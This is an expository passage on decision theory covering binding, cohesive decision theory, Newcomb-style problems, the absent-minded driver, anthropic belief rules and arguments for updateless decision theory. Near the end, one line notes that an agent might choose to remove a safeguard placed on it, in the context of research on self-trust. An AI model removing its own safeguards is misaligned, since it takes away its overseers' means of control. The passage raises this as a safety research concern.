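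They also reject the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. People face particular decisions at particular times, and a rule about the whole sequence would not motivate them at any of those times. On this view, Eve's problem is that she cannot bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a course of action. If she could, she would be able to commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. The commitment would have to be extremely firm, because if each later piece carried even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of a lapse, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

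Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He understands binding as having an extra option for each complete strategy, which leads directly to the outcome of following that strategy. Extra willpower would not be enough, because an agent who plans by CDT and always carries out the plan still gets the outcome that CDT leads to.

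The principle would affect three other debates.

*Whether getting rich is evidence of rationality.* One-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up richer than two-boxers. Causal theorists reply that evidential decision theory makes people poor in other problems, such as the one with transparent boxes. Arntzenius gives another example, in which an agent bets on ten baseball games and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. A winning bet pays more on the Red Sox and a losing bet costs less, so an evidential reasoner always backs them and expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal reasoner ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and expects to win $7.

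An evidential reasoner who could bind itself beforehand would bet on the Yankees and would leave the $1,000 in the transparent problem, so the Binding Principle excuses EDT's failures in both problems. The principle does not excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before the agent was born, because no commitment could then have caused a better prediction. The argument from riches therefore favours EDT if the principle is accepted, and otherwise counts against both theories or neither. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks the argument shows little in any case, because for almost any two theories there are problems in which one does better on average than the other.

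It seems good for the strategy a decision theory recommends to be the one its followers end up carrying out. We shouldn't expect this of agents who will forget things, change their values or lapse. But EDT fails this test in the transparent boxes case even for agents who will do none of these, and CDT fails it in Satan's apple. Both pass if the agent can bind itself to a strategy.

One case raises the question of whether CDT is unstable. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he knows that Death is waiting in whichever city he was reliably predicted to choose. Once he leans towards one city, CDT favours the other. In a version by Reed Richter, he starts halfway between them and chooses one step at a time, with five hours until nightfall and an hour's walk to either city. He can foresee that if he follows CDT, he will wander back and forth for four hours before heading for the nearer city.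 If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there.

### Meacham's reply

Having shown how much the Binding Principle would do for the standard theories, Meacham argues against it:

1. A decision problem consists of an agent's degrees of belief, its utilities and the acts available to it. The power to bind oneself adds acts, so an agent who has it faces a different problem.
2. If a theory gives a bad answer in one problem, a good answer in a different problem does not cancel it. To say that Eve would have been fine with binding is to say that she would have been fine in some other situation.
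3. Philosophers have generally been sceptical of a parallel excuse, that CDT's instability doesn't matter because it disappears for agents who can randomise. A man who can toss a coin that Death cannot foresee has a 50 per cent chance of survival, where before he had almost none, so his situation has changed completely.
4. A weaker principle is plausible. If no decision theory can avoid a bad result without binding, the result is not the fault of any particular theory.
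5. But some theories do keep Eve in the Garden without binding, so the weaker principle does not protect CDT or EDT.

He concludes that Eve's loss counts against the standard theories, though perhaps not decisively. Defenders of CDT can accept this argument against the Binding Principle and still insist that each of Eve's choices was correct. They would then be relying on their claim that rationality applies only to single choices, and would have to deny that her predictable ruin counts against their theory at all.

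### Cohesive decision theory

To support the fifth premise, Meacham constructs a theory that tells agents to act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act. He defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy S as

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is its initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that it follows S. The supposition can be evidential or causal. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and the agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to the problem it is in. Since a decision problem includes the agent's current beliefs, what it has learned still affects what it does. It needs no earlier commitment, foresight or special willpower, and Meacham contrasts his theory with Gauthier's and McClennen's on this point.

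That independence causes a problem in Satan's apple. Where no strategy is best, Meacham lets an agent choose any that comes close enough. Cohesive decision theory therefore permits Eve to stop at some point but does not require it. At each piece she can find a nearly best strategy that includes taking it, and if she keeps switching between such strategies she can take every piece. The theories of Gauthier and McClennen forbid this if she has planned where to stop. UDT 1.1 could also avoid it by using a fixed rule to pick one strategy, since the rule would give the same stopping point every time.

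A common complaint is that reasonable people act on their current beliefs instead of their initial ones. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. He says we should accept the theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct, but admits that some are not. Under the evidential version, people should leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million. The theory also implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar, even though she believes she will probably drink, because it ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them and ignores the risk that she won't. If that risk is large, the sophisticated chooser, who stays at home, seems wiser.

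UDT can avoid this difficulty. If the drinker's decision algorithm does not control what she orders, her order is not one of its outputs, and the algorithm can treat a lapse as a fact about its environment.

In an online exchange about academic forerunners of UDT, Dai agreed that cohesive decision theory seems equivalent to updateless EDT or updateless CDT, depending on the version. He thought it still lacked the other part of his proposal, in which the agent chooses the output of an algorithm that other systems may also be running. This matters most for the causal version, under which an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before the agent was born. In the mechanised-graph model of updateless CDT, the agent takes one box, but only because the model places the choice of policy before the prediction.

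Another participant, who knew the academic literature well, doubted that UDT was rigorous enough to attract philosophers. Philosophers have discussed resolute choice in detail since the 1990s, although this participant's impression was that most of them think it irrational or incoherent. Resolute choice also demands less than UDT, because a resolute agent keeps to the plan it preferred at the start but doesn't have to rank plans by expected utility under a prior. Dai conceded that he knew of no rigorous formulation of UDT without serious open problems, and described UDT as a promising direction to explore.

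Meacham also sketches a version for many agents, in which each agent ranks strategies that assign acts to every possible agent. This version would not by itself lead people with different values to cooperate, because each person would rank the strategies by their own utilities.

### A plan that CDT does not carry out

Satan's apple involves infinitely many choices, but the plan an agent would make early can differ from its later choices even when there are only two. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a two-choice case to challenge the main argument for two-boxing, which is that one should not choose an act when one knows that a particular alternative would be better. Ahmed holds that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts, and CDT violates it for sequences.

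Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds a coin to Ahmed's case and calls the result "Newcomb Insurance With A Coin". It has two stages:

- In stage 1, the agent faces a clear box that is empty and an opaque box that contains $100 if and only if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent can take one box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor infallibly foresees the agent's choice, including a choice to toss, but cannot foresee how the coin lands.
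- In stage 2, before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about the number of boxes. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

The six plans have these payoffs, averaged over the coin where the agent tosses it:

| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
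| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Schwarz favours a form of CDT that he calls best-equilibrium CDT. An agent may choose an option only if that option still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent takes into account that it is choosing it. If several options meet this condition, the agent should pick the one with the best expected result.

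Suppose first that the agent can settle both stages at once. If it settles on one box, it can be sure the predictor expected this, and taking two boxes and betting "wrong" would then pay $175. If it settles on two boxes, taking one and betting "wrong" would pay $75, which is more than either two-box plan pays when the predictor expects two boxes. If it settles on tossing, both predictions are equally likely. Tossing and betting "wrong" is worth $75 on average, and nothing else is worth more. This is therefore the only plan the agent can rationally choose.

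Now suppose that the agent makes the choices one after the other. In stage 2, it should bet "right" if it chose a number of boxes outright, since the predictor foresaw that. If it tossed the coin, the predictor had only an even chance, and a bet on "wrong" gains $25 on average. Knowing this, the agent has three stable choices in stage 1:

- taking one box, which leads to $125;
- taking two boxes, which leads to $25;
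- tossing the coin, which leads to $75 on average.

One-boxing is stable because of the bet. An agent that expects to take one box knows that the $100 is there. If it took both boxes, the empty box would add nothing and it would lose the bet, leaving a total of $25. Tossing the coin would average $125, which is no better than taking one box. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore takes one box and bets "right", although the only plan it would have chosen is to toss and bet "wrong". The agent's values do not change between the stages, and it learns nothing new about the world.

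### Whether every good plan must be one the agent can carry out

The principle of Dynamic Consistency fails in both directions here, because the agent cannot carry out the plan it could choose and instead carries out one it could not choose.

Schwarz blames the principle, arguing in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that an agent in stage 1 controls only what it does in stage 1 and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Neither player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can bring about mutual cooperation alone. Similarly, the one-boxer may notice that taking two boxes and betting on "wrong" would have paid $175, but it can't make both changes in a single stage. Asking which plan it would choose wrongly assumes that it can control both stages at once.

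That power would also make the agent worse off. The agent earns $125 by choosing one stage at a time and only $75 on average by choosing a plan. Schwarz explains that control over both stages lets an agent make at least as much of whatever is in the box, but also makes the box likely to hold less, because the predictor knows that an agent with that control cannot stably intend to take one box. He thinks that when people feel a good plan must be one they can carry out, they are not imagining a case where the ability to plan gives them worse options. The case also counts against the advice of Arntzenius and colleagues that rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves.

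A causal theorist who wants an agent's later acts to match its earlier plans can drop the requirement to pick the best stable option. This permissive form of CDT allows the agent to toss the coin and then bet "wrong". Schwarz argues that, except in some odd cases, where the agent is unsure what it would do later, permissive CDT always allows the agent to carry out a plan that it allows the agent to choose. But it permits the plan worth $75 when $125 is available.

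There is no conflict here for an agent using UDT, at least in its evidential form. The six plans, in the order of the table, are worth $125, $75, $25, −$25, $25 and $75 under this theory. The agent plans to take one box and bet on "right", and then does both. An agent using EDT does the same without being updateless. So the conflict comes from holding the prediction fixed while comparing plans, and Newcomb Insurance With A Coin is not an argument for ignoring what one has observed.

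An agent following best-equilibrium CDT can even abandon a plan halfway. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press a second, and a predictor has wired the buttons based on her prediction of what the agent will do. The agent's only stable plan is to press both, which pays $10. Pressing only the first would pay $12, but an agent who planned that would see that pressing neither would pay $15. Once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer get the $15. Stopping there is now a stable choice that pays $12, so the agent stops.

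In that case the agent gains by dropping its plan, but an agent can also lose money by foreseeing its own later choices. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, discusses an example by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which an agent can pay 20 cents to avoid a second stage. In that stage it may buy one of two boxes for $1, and a reliable predictor has put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy. Because the agent can buy only one, at least one box has an even chance or better of holding $3, and a causal reasoner thinks that box is worth buying. It will probably find the box empty. A sophisticated causal reasoner foresees this and pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept the money by entering the second stage and buying neither box.

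The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raised a harder case in the comments on Schwarz's post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. The box that the predictor expected the agent to end up with is empty, the next one holds $100, and the third holds a bill for $100. If x is the agent's probability that it will keep its first box, then keeping that box is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is better by $40 whatever x is, so a causal reasoner always pays. But no causal reasoner would plan to pick a box and then exchange it, because picking the second box first gives the same result and saves $60.

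Schwarz replied that CDT allows no outright choice of a plan here, only indecision or a random choice. If the agent randomises and then learns which box it has picked, it has received new information between the stages, which his principles exclude. He still found the case worrying, because the agent would prefer not to exchange its box before learning which one it had, but would prefer to exchange it afterwards, whichever box it was. An evidential reasoner, updateless or not, keeps its first box and loses nothing.

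## Forgetful agents and the absent-minded driver

The agents in these sequences remember what they have done. A forgetful agent can meet the same observation twice in one history and not know which of the two occasions it is on. Defenders of case-by-case choice could reply that such an agent falls short of its best policy only because it has the wrong beliefs about where it is. On this view, an agent with the right beliefs could judge each act on its merits and still do what the best policy says.

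### Two exits that look alike

The standard test case comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. He knows that he is absent-minded and that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

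If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his policy is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3. Randomising helps only because he is absent-minded. Following Isbell's 1957 result, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent who never meets the same observation twice in one history always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any randomised one.

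An updateless driver has one input, "I am at an intersection", and responds to it by continuing with probability 2/3.

### Reconsidering at the intersection

An updateful driver sets out with the same plan but thinks again when he reaches an intersection. On 900 such trips he would reach the first intersection 900 times and the second 600 times. He therefore gives probability 900/1,500, or 3/5, to being at the first. He then asks which value of p would be best from here on. If he is at the first intersection, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

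3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

His expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to his plan. So he now wants to exit twice as often as he planned. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every intersection would average only 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because the driver's preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing. He knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

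The calculation is wrong because it holds the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 fixed while p varies. The driver reaches the second intersection on 600 trips out of 900 only because he continues at the first with probability 2/3. With p = 1/3, he would reach it on 300. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, a state of the world must not depend on the agent's act, but "being at the second intersection" does.

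The driver could try to correct this by revising his beliefs to fit the new plan, then revising the plan to fit the new beliefs, until neither changes. That happens when he exits with probability 5/9. His expected payoff is then 32/27, or about 1.19, which is still less than he would get by following the original plan.

*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that we can and should formulate decision problems so that an agent never faces two indistinguishable choices on the same path, and that the paradox then disappears.

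### Changing only the present act

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this makes him inconsistent. In the solution associated with them, the driver chooses only what he does at the current intersection and treats what he does at the other one as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein, thanking Aumann and Roger Myerson, describe a version in which a separate "self" makes each choice and expects the other self to stick to the plan.

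Let the driver hold the other choice at p = 2/3 and keep his belief of 3/5:

- Exiting now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continuing now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two acts tie, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

The tie is no accident. If the driver's plan is to continue with probability p, he gives probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first intersection, and continuing is better than exiting by

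(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², the rate at which the whole policy's value rises with p. At the best policy that slope is zero, so the two acts are equally good. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in problems of this kind every policy that is best under the prior passes the test. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the approach to games with several players and show that every finite game has such an equilibrium.

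Piccione and Rubinstein still had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. A driver who decides to exit more often might reasonably expect to keep to that decision at the next intersection, in which case he is choosing more than one act. They found it appealing both to treat him this way and to treat him as choosing only his current act, but thought neither approach valid in every case. They did consider it obvious that the driver should commit himself to the original plan.

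Since exiting and continuing look equally good to the driver, he has no reason to abandon the plan, but also no reason to follow it. If he settled every such tie by exiting, he would end up in the disastrous area every time. The instruction to continue two times in three comes only from the policy.

### Two rules for beliefs about location

The repair also depends on the figure of 3/5, which follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under this rule, the probability of being on a given occasion is proportional to the number of times one expects that occasion to occur:

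P(s) = E[number of times s occurs] / E[number of occasions in total]

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), each possible history keeps its prior probability, and the agent divides that probability equally among the occasions in that history. With p = 2/3, the driver exits at the first intersection on a third of his trips and sees both intersections on the rest. He therefore assigns probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 to being at the first.

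Philosophers usually compare SIA and SSA using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. After heads they wake her once, and after tails they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3, because one of the three possible wakings follows heads. SSA gives it 1/2, because she was certain to wake whichever way the coin landed. People therefore call the two positions "thirding" and "halfing".

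*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes two solution concepts for forgetful agents. One pairs EDT with a form of halfing, and the other uses thirding, which the literature pairs with CDT. The absent-minded driver problem shows why these pairings make sense. The table lists the value of p at which each combination of CDT or EDT with halfing or thirding settles, assuming that CDT varies only the present act and EDT treats a choice of p as evidence about both intersections.

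| Theory and belief rule | Probability of continuing | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.67 | 1.33 |

CDT counts the effects of one act at a time, so it needs a rule that gives weight to every arrival at an intersection. EDT already counts everything the driver does on a trip. With SIA, it values the policy at 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), an average over arrivals that counts the longer trips twice. With SSA, it counts each trip once, so the value is 4p − 3p².

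A bet that Piccione and Rubinstein describe shows how an agent can lose money when its rule for assigning probabilities doesn't match its decision theory. A coin decides whether the agent passes one intersection or two, and at each one somebody offers it a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one and loses $1 if there are two. Under SSA, each possibility has a probability of 1/2, so an agent that judges each bet alone accepts. It wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein regard this as a kind of money pump. But an evidential reasoner with the same beliefs refuses the bet, because it knows that if it accepts once it accepts every time, and that doing so loses 45 cents on average.

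Generalised double halving, the kind of halfing that Tewolde and colleagues pair with EDT, divides a history's probability only among occasions on which the agent observes what it is observing now. Single halfing, the usual form of SSA, also includes occasions on which the agent observes something else. This can lead Beauty to think, before the coin toss, that heads is more likely than tails, because tails would bring more wakings and make it less likely that she is at this early point. The two kinds give the same answer for the driver because he sees the same thing at every intersection.

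If an agent's choices affect one another only through forgetting or exact copies, EDT with double halving selects the best response to each observation, given the agent's responses to the others. The agent can still end up with $10 in the coin game, where a better pair of answers pays $20, because correct beliefs about its location aren't enough to coordinate its responses to different observations.

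### Treating a prediction as a copy of oneself

Beliefs about location might also help with predictors. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from a suggestion that several others had made. A person facing Newcomb's problem may be a simulation that the predictor is running to find out what the real person will do. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Outside it, one-boxing just costs $1,000. If the two are equally likely, one-boxing is better by

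0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so a causal reasoner takes one box, for purely causal reasons.

The approach also works with a predictor that is right only 75 per cent of the time. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random after heads, and runs a simulation after tails. Under SIA, the agent has a 1/3 probability of being in the simulation, and one-boxing is better by about $332,667 in expectation. The agent faces the choice 1.5 times on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, which equals the advantage of the one-boxing policy under the prior.

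The same reasoning can make an updateful agent pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that after heads the predictor simulates the agent seeing tails. An agent that sees tails can't rule out heads, because it might be in the simulation. Even after it updates on all its evidence, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as under the prior, so it pays.

This result depends on some large assumptions. A simulated agent must care how much money the real one gets. The agent must also think it could be a simulation, which is hard to believe when the predictor is a driver reading its face. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even if nobody runs a simulation, as long as the thing it identifies with will act exactly as it does. They also argue against restricting the agent to occasions that match everything it sees.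 Twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma might wear shoes of different colours, so each could be sure of not being the other, but their choices would still be correlated.

Their general model contains "dependants", parts of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A dependence function gives the probabilities of each dependant's actions for every policy the agent might have. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might select has the highest causal expected utility for an agent that expects to follow that policy. For a driver who uses CDT and SIA, continuing with probability 2/3 is ratifiable.

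One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her at each waking, doing what the majority does with probability 5/6, and otherwise doing the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so SIA gives her a probability of 1/7 of being real. She then has three ratifiable policies:

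| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these is her best policy, but cooperating with probability 0.36 passes the same test and is her worst.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is always ratifiable when a finite number of simulations can reproduce the dependence exactly. This is possible only if F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions, here p and 1 − p, with no negative coefficients. The F above meets this condition because it equals (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³. In a second version of the example, a drug sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, and F contains a square root, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. For such cases they propose a rule called Generalised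 Generalised Thirding, which needs no simulations. It weights the probability of being each dependant by how strongly that dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. In the second version, Dorothea can give probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora. Cooperating is then better by 1/6, and always cooperating, her best policy, is ratifiable.

The rule works whenever the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning roughly that they have no jumps or corners. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any action would improve it to first order. The best policy is always ratifiable, but so are policies that are only locally optimal, and some that are not even locally optimal.

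It is doubtful whether the probabilities in these results are really beliefs. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation at each waking and ignored it, Dorothea's probability of being real would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the same policies would still be ratifiable. An agent also has to know how everything around it responds to its policy before it can work out where it probably is, and with that knowledge it could compare the policies directly.

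### Problems that no belief rule solves

Cooper and colleagues also describe simple problems in which changing the agent's beliefs about its location cannot make CDT endorse the best policy.

In the first, an agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if it foresaw any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink.

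An agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain it 1. If it is the predictor's forecast, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will leave the bottle alone and poison would hurt nobody. The agent therefore prefers to drink as long as it gives some probability to being real. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens under every belief rule that meets two conditions. The rule must give some probability to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist, and let the agent think its choice affects what that copy does. It must also give no probability to situations that cannot arise under the policy. The result holds for both SSA and SIA.

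The wine problem needs a predictor that can distinguish a probability of zero from one in a billion. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives a reason to think such predictors are rare. Even an observer with the agent's source code might be unable to extract the exact probabilities and would then have to estimate them by sampling, so its predictions would depend continuously on those probabilities.

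The second problem doesn't need such precision. It modifies Oesterheld and Conitzer's problem, in which an agent can buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. The predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box the simulation didn't buy, or in a random box if the simulation bought neither. If the agent and the simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average, and CDT with SIA endorses it. But if any random device gives both of them the same result, whichever box the agent buys will be empty, so it should buy neither.

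A causal reasoner can't accept this because, as in the original offer, at least one box always looks worth buying, whatever the reasoner believes about the simulation. If the reasoner is the simulation and expects the real agent to buy nothing, it has no preference, so any probability of being real is enough to make it want a box. Cooper and colleagues find that dropping the ratifiability requirement doesn't help here either.

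They show that using a belief rule that breaks their two conditions has a drawback too. In one family of simple problems, any rule that always made CDT endorse the best policy would also make it endorse every policy that gives both available actions some chance, so CDT would offer no guidance among those policies.

### Choosing between ratifiable policies

The positive results weaken one argument for UDT. When the environment responds smoothly to an agent's policy, the agent can update on everything it observes, consider only its present act and still see no reason to depart from the best policy. So forgetfulness and accurate predictors are not enough to show that such an agent must choose badly.

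But an agent that finds nothing wrong with the best policy may still follow a worse one, as the pessimistic agent does in the coin game. The driver gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first intersection only because he already expects to continue two times in three. Dorothea's beliefs can likewise support her best policy or her worst, depending on which one she expects to follow.

Learning from experience doesn't necessarily lead to the best policy either. In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learners, programs that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner can't settle on one-boxing even though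 one-boxing earns more.

A causal theorist could add that an agent should choose the ratifiable policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. Dorothea would then cooperate with probability 0.88, as UDT recommends. But to follow this rule she has to compare whole policies by the prior, which case-by-case choice was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule also doesn't help with the poisoned wine, because never drinking is not ratifiable, so the rule excludes it.

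## Arguments for acting from one policy

Dorothea can use the prior to find her best policy, but she may still ask why she should follow it once she is awake and has a choice to make. UDT's defenders give three main arguments for doing so. The first is about how well agents do on average, the second is about whether an agent can trust its later self, and the third is about what makes a set of decisions the work of a single agent.

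### The argument from performance

1. The best way of choosing is the one with the highest expected utility under the prior.
2. Following the best policy has at least as high an expected utility under the prior as any way of choosing that involves updating, and sometimes a higher one.
3. An agent should still choose in the best way after it has observed something.

If these premises are true, an agent in counterfactual mugging should pay after tails.

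Premise 2 follows mostly from arithmetic. An agent that updates does something after each observation, so its behaviour amounts to a policy, and UDT 1.1 will choose that policy if no other is better. The reverse does not hold, because an agent that is certain the coin landed tails and ranks acts by their results cannot adopt the policy of paying.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows how closely a policy can match the behavior of an agent that updates. In its version of the game, the predictor asks for $10 after heads and, after tails, pays $100 to an agent that would have paid after heads. The coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay if the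 probability of heads is below 10/11. If the practice tosses are ten heads in a row, the estimated probability is 11/12, so the agent refuses.

Now suppose that after tails the predictor pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over the practice runs the agent might have seen. If a given run has probability w, choosing to pay after seeing it costs the agent at most 10w dollars on average and adds 50w dollars to the expected prize. The agent should therefore pay no matter which run it has seen. It uses the evidence if the predictor does and otherwise ignores it.

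One objection to premise 2 is that an environment might reward agents for updating. Somebody could give a million dollars to every agent whose code contains an updating step, and two agents with the same policy would then fare differently if only one of them had that step. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with a fairness assumption. They think it unfair to punish an agent for how it thinks, just as it would be unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python.

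*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets stricter conditions for a fair test. It ranks theories by the average utility of the agents who follow them, assuming that the agents' models are correct and that a theory affects utility only through the act it implies. Under these assumptions, CDT does better than EDT, and a theory called PDT does best. In the paper's smoking example, every CDT agent smokes, while PDT agents abstain if abstaining would be better in their own case. Newcomb's predictor violates the second assumption if it fills the box because of the agent's theory, since the agent's act doesn't cause the million to be there. So average performance supports UDT only if Newcomb's predictor counts as a fair test. Defenders can say that it does, because the predictor responds to what the agent would do, and an agent can choose its act but not the programming language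 it is written in. Causal theorists will answer that the prediction is also out of the agent's control by the time it chooses.

*On Functional Decision Theory* disputes premise 1 with the usual defence of two-boxing, that the results of a pattern of behaviour do not measure how rational it is. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, worries instead that judging decision theories by their results already requires a decision theory. This test is attractive because all sides might agree that we use a decision theory to get what we want. But a theory can do badly in some situations and well in others, and we need a decision theory to weigh these against each other, even if we just take an average under the prior.

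The reply is that CDT and EDT themselves use this average before the coin lands, when both favour arranging to pay, so their defenders can hardly reject it as a measure at that stage. They deny only premise 3, the claim that the agent should still use the average later.

Paying is worth $4,950 under the prior, but this is an average over two branches, and an agent that knows which branch it is in need not care about that average. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a post from the LessWrong community, grants that the updateless act is, to a first approximation, bad from the agent's current perspective, and looks for a justification that doesn't assume UDT.

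A defender can answer that an agent which stops going by the average once it knows the outcome will never win the $10,000, because the predictor foresees this. But that is a reason to have been disposed to pay from the start, and it may not be a reason to pay after seeing tails. Soares and Fallenstein describe a parallel in the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical copies. Someone programming an agent that will face its own copy should not use CDT, but someone who can alter one of the agents after the copying should make it defect, which is the CDT choice. An agent that has seen tails resembles the second programmer.

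The argument therefore gives a strong reason to build an agent that pays, or to become one in time, but premise 3 needs more support. SMK, a LessWrong commenter, thinks discussions often treat three questions as one, though their answers may well differ: whether updatelessness is rationally compelling, whether we should build updateless AI systems, and whether some agents will commit themselves to being updateless.

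### The argument from self-trust

Before the toss, a causal or evidential reasoner would pay to bind its later self. The next argument is that this suggests a flaw in the reasoner's theory.

1. An agent that would pay to change what its later self chooses does not trust that self.
2. Agents that update would sometimes pay for this even when the later self has the same values and follows the same theory, whereas an updateless agent would not.
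3. A correct theory of rational choice never gives an agent reason to distrust such a later self.

Demski and colleagues distinguish an agent-moment (an agent at the time of a single decision) from an agent-over-time (a collection of agent-moments that we group into one identity). One agent-moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify it when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, so that the agent has no motive to change those properties. Demski and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the agent would choose to remove it.

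The argument depends only on what the agent would pay to interfere with its later self, so the definition of trust doesn't need to capture everything we mean by the word. It may seem wrong to call every wish to interfere a lack of trust, since the agent that binds itself before the toss thinks its later self will be better informed and will reason without error. It just wants a different result. But an agent that would pay up to $4,950 to stop itself from using its own theory has some practical objection to that theory. A more serious difficulty is that trust, defined this way, depends on which modifications are available. Any theory looks trustworthy if there are few enough of them, so results about trust have to list the modifications they allow.

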